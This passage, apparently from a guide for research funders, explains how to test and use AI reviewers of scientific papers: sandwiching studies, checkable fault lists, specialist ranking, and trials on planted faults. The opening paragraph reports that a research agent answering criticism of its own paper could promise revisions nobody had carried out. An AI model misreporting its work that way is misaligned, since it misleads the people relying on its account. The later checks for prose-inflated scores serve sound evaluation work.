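The exchange made all three worse. The agent playing the author only defended the paper, and no opponent answered it on equal terms, so this was not a proper debate. The reply could also promise revisions that nobody had carried out. Even so, the result is a reason for caution when a funder lets a research agent answer criticism of its own paper and then asks an AI reviewer whether the answer was good enough.

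Researchers could use ratings like Kim and colleagues' to run a proper sandwiching test on research. Non-specialists would read a paper and a set of criticisms, then decide which criticisms were correct. Some would also see a debate over each criticism. The researchers would check these decisions against the scientists' ratings, which are imperfect because two scientists often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong. The researchers would therefore need criticisms that several specialists had rated, and should report results separately for those that depend on a field's norms, since outsiders need the most help with them.

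### Putting an AI reviewer to work

The programme officer can get more from an AI reviewer by asking for faults she can check than by asking for a score. For each fault, she asks which passage it is in, what the evidence is, what she would find if the reviewer were wrong, and whether the paper's main conclusion would still hold if the reviewer were right. She then sorts the faults by who can check them.

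| Complaint | First check | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Something is missing from the paper | Search the paper and its supplementary files | The programme officer |
| The code differs from the description | Compare the lines concerned and run them | A programmer |
| An earlier paper did the same thing | Open that paper and match the steps | The programme officer, then the earlier paper's authors |
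| The study falls below the usual standard | Ask what is usual in this field | A specialist |
| The result does not matter | Ask who would do anything differently because of it | A specialist |

If the manuscript is a proof, she can ask the reviewer for the first step it cannot justify and a small example in which that step fails. A mathematician can often check such an example in minutes. She learns little if the reviewer offers only a general doubt.

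The programme officer should then have a specialist rank the remaining faults, which the AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations did badly. The specialist should first spend half an hour with the paper and write down her own objections. If she reads the AI's list first, it may direct her attention, and she may overlook a fault that AI reviewers miss. She then marks each item on the combined list as fatal, repairable, normal in the field or wrong. The programme officer can add the items marked as normal to the instructions the next time she has a paper from that field reviewed.

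Before relying on an AI reviewer, she should test it on papers of known quality from the same field. A specialist could supply ten sound papers and ten with serious faults, preferably too recent for the model to have seen in training. Some of the faults should be ones that only people in the field would recognise, since a test of textbook errors will make the reviewer look better than it is. She then counts the faults it finds and the sound papers it wrongly judges to be seriously flawed. A perfect result on so few papers is still weak evidence, because a reviewer that misses 14% of such planted faults would catch 20 out of 20 about one time in 20.

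She can add two checks to the test with little extra work. The first is to have a language model rewrite a weak paper without changing the research, and submit both versions. If the rewritten version scores clearly higher, the prose is raising the score. The second is to have the same paper reviewed under slightly different instructions and see whether the verdict changes. Apart from that change, she should use the same model, instructions and files in the test as in the real reviews, and she should repeat the test whenever the developer replaces the model.
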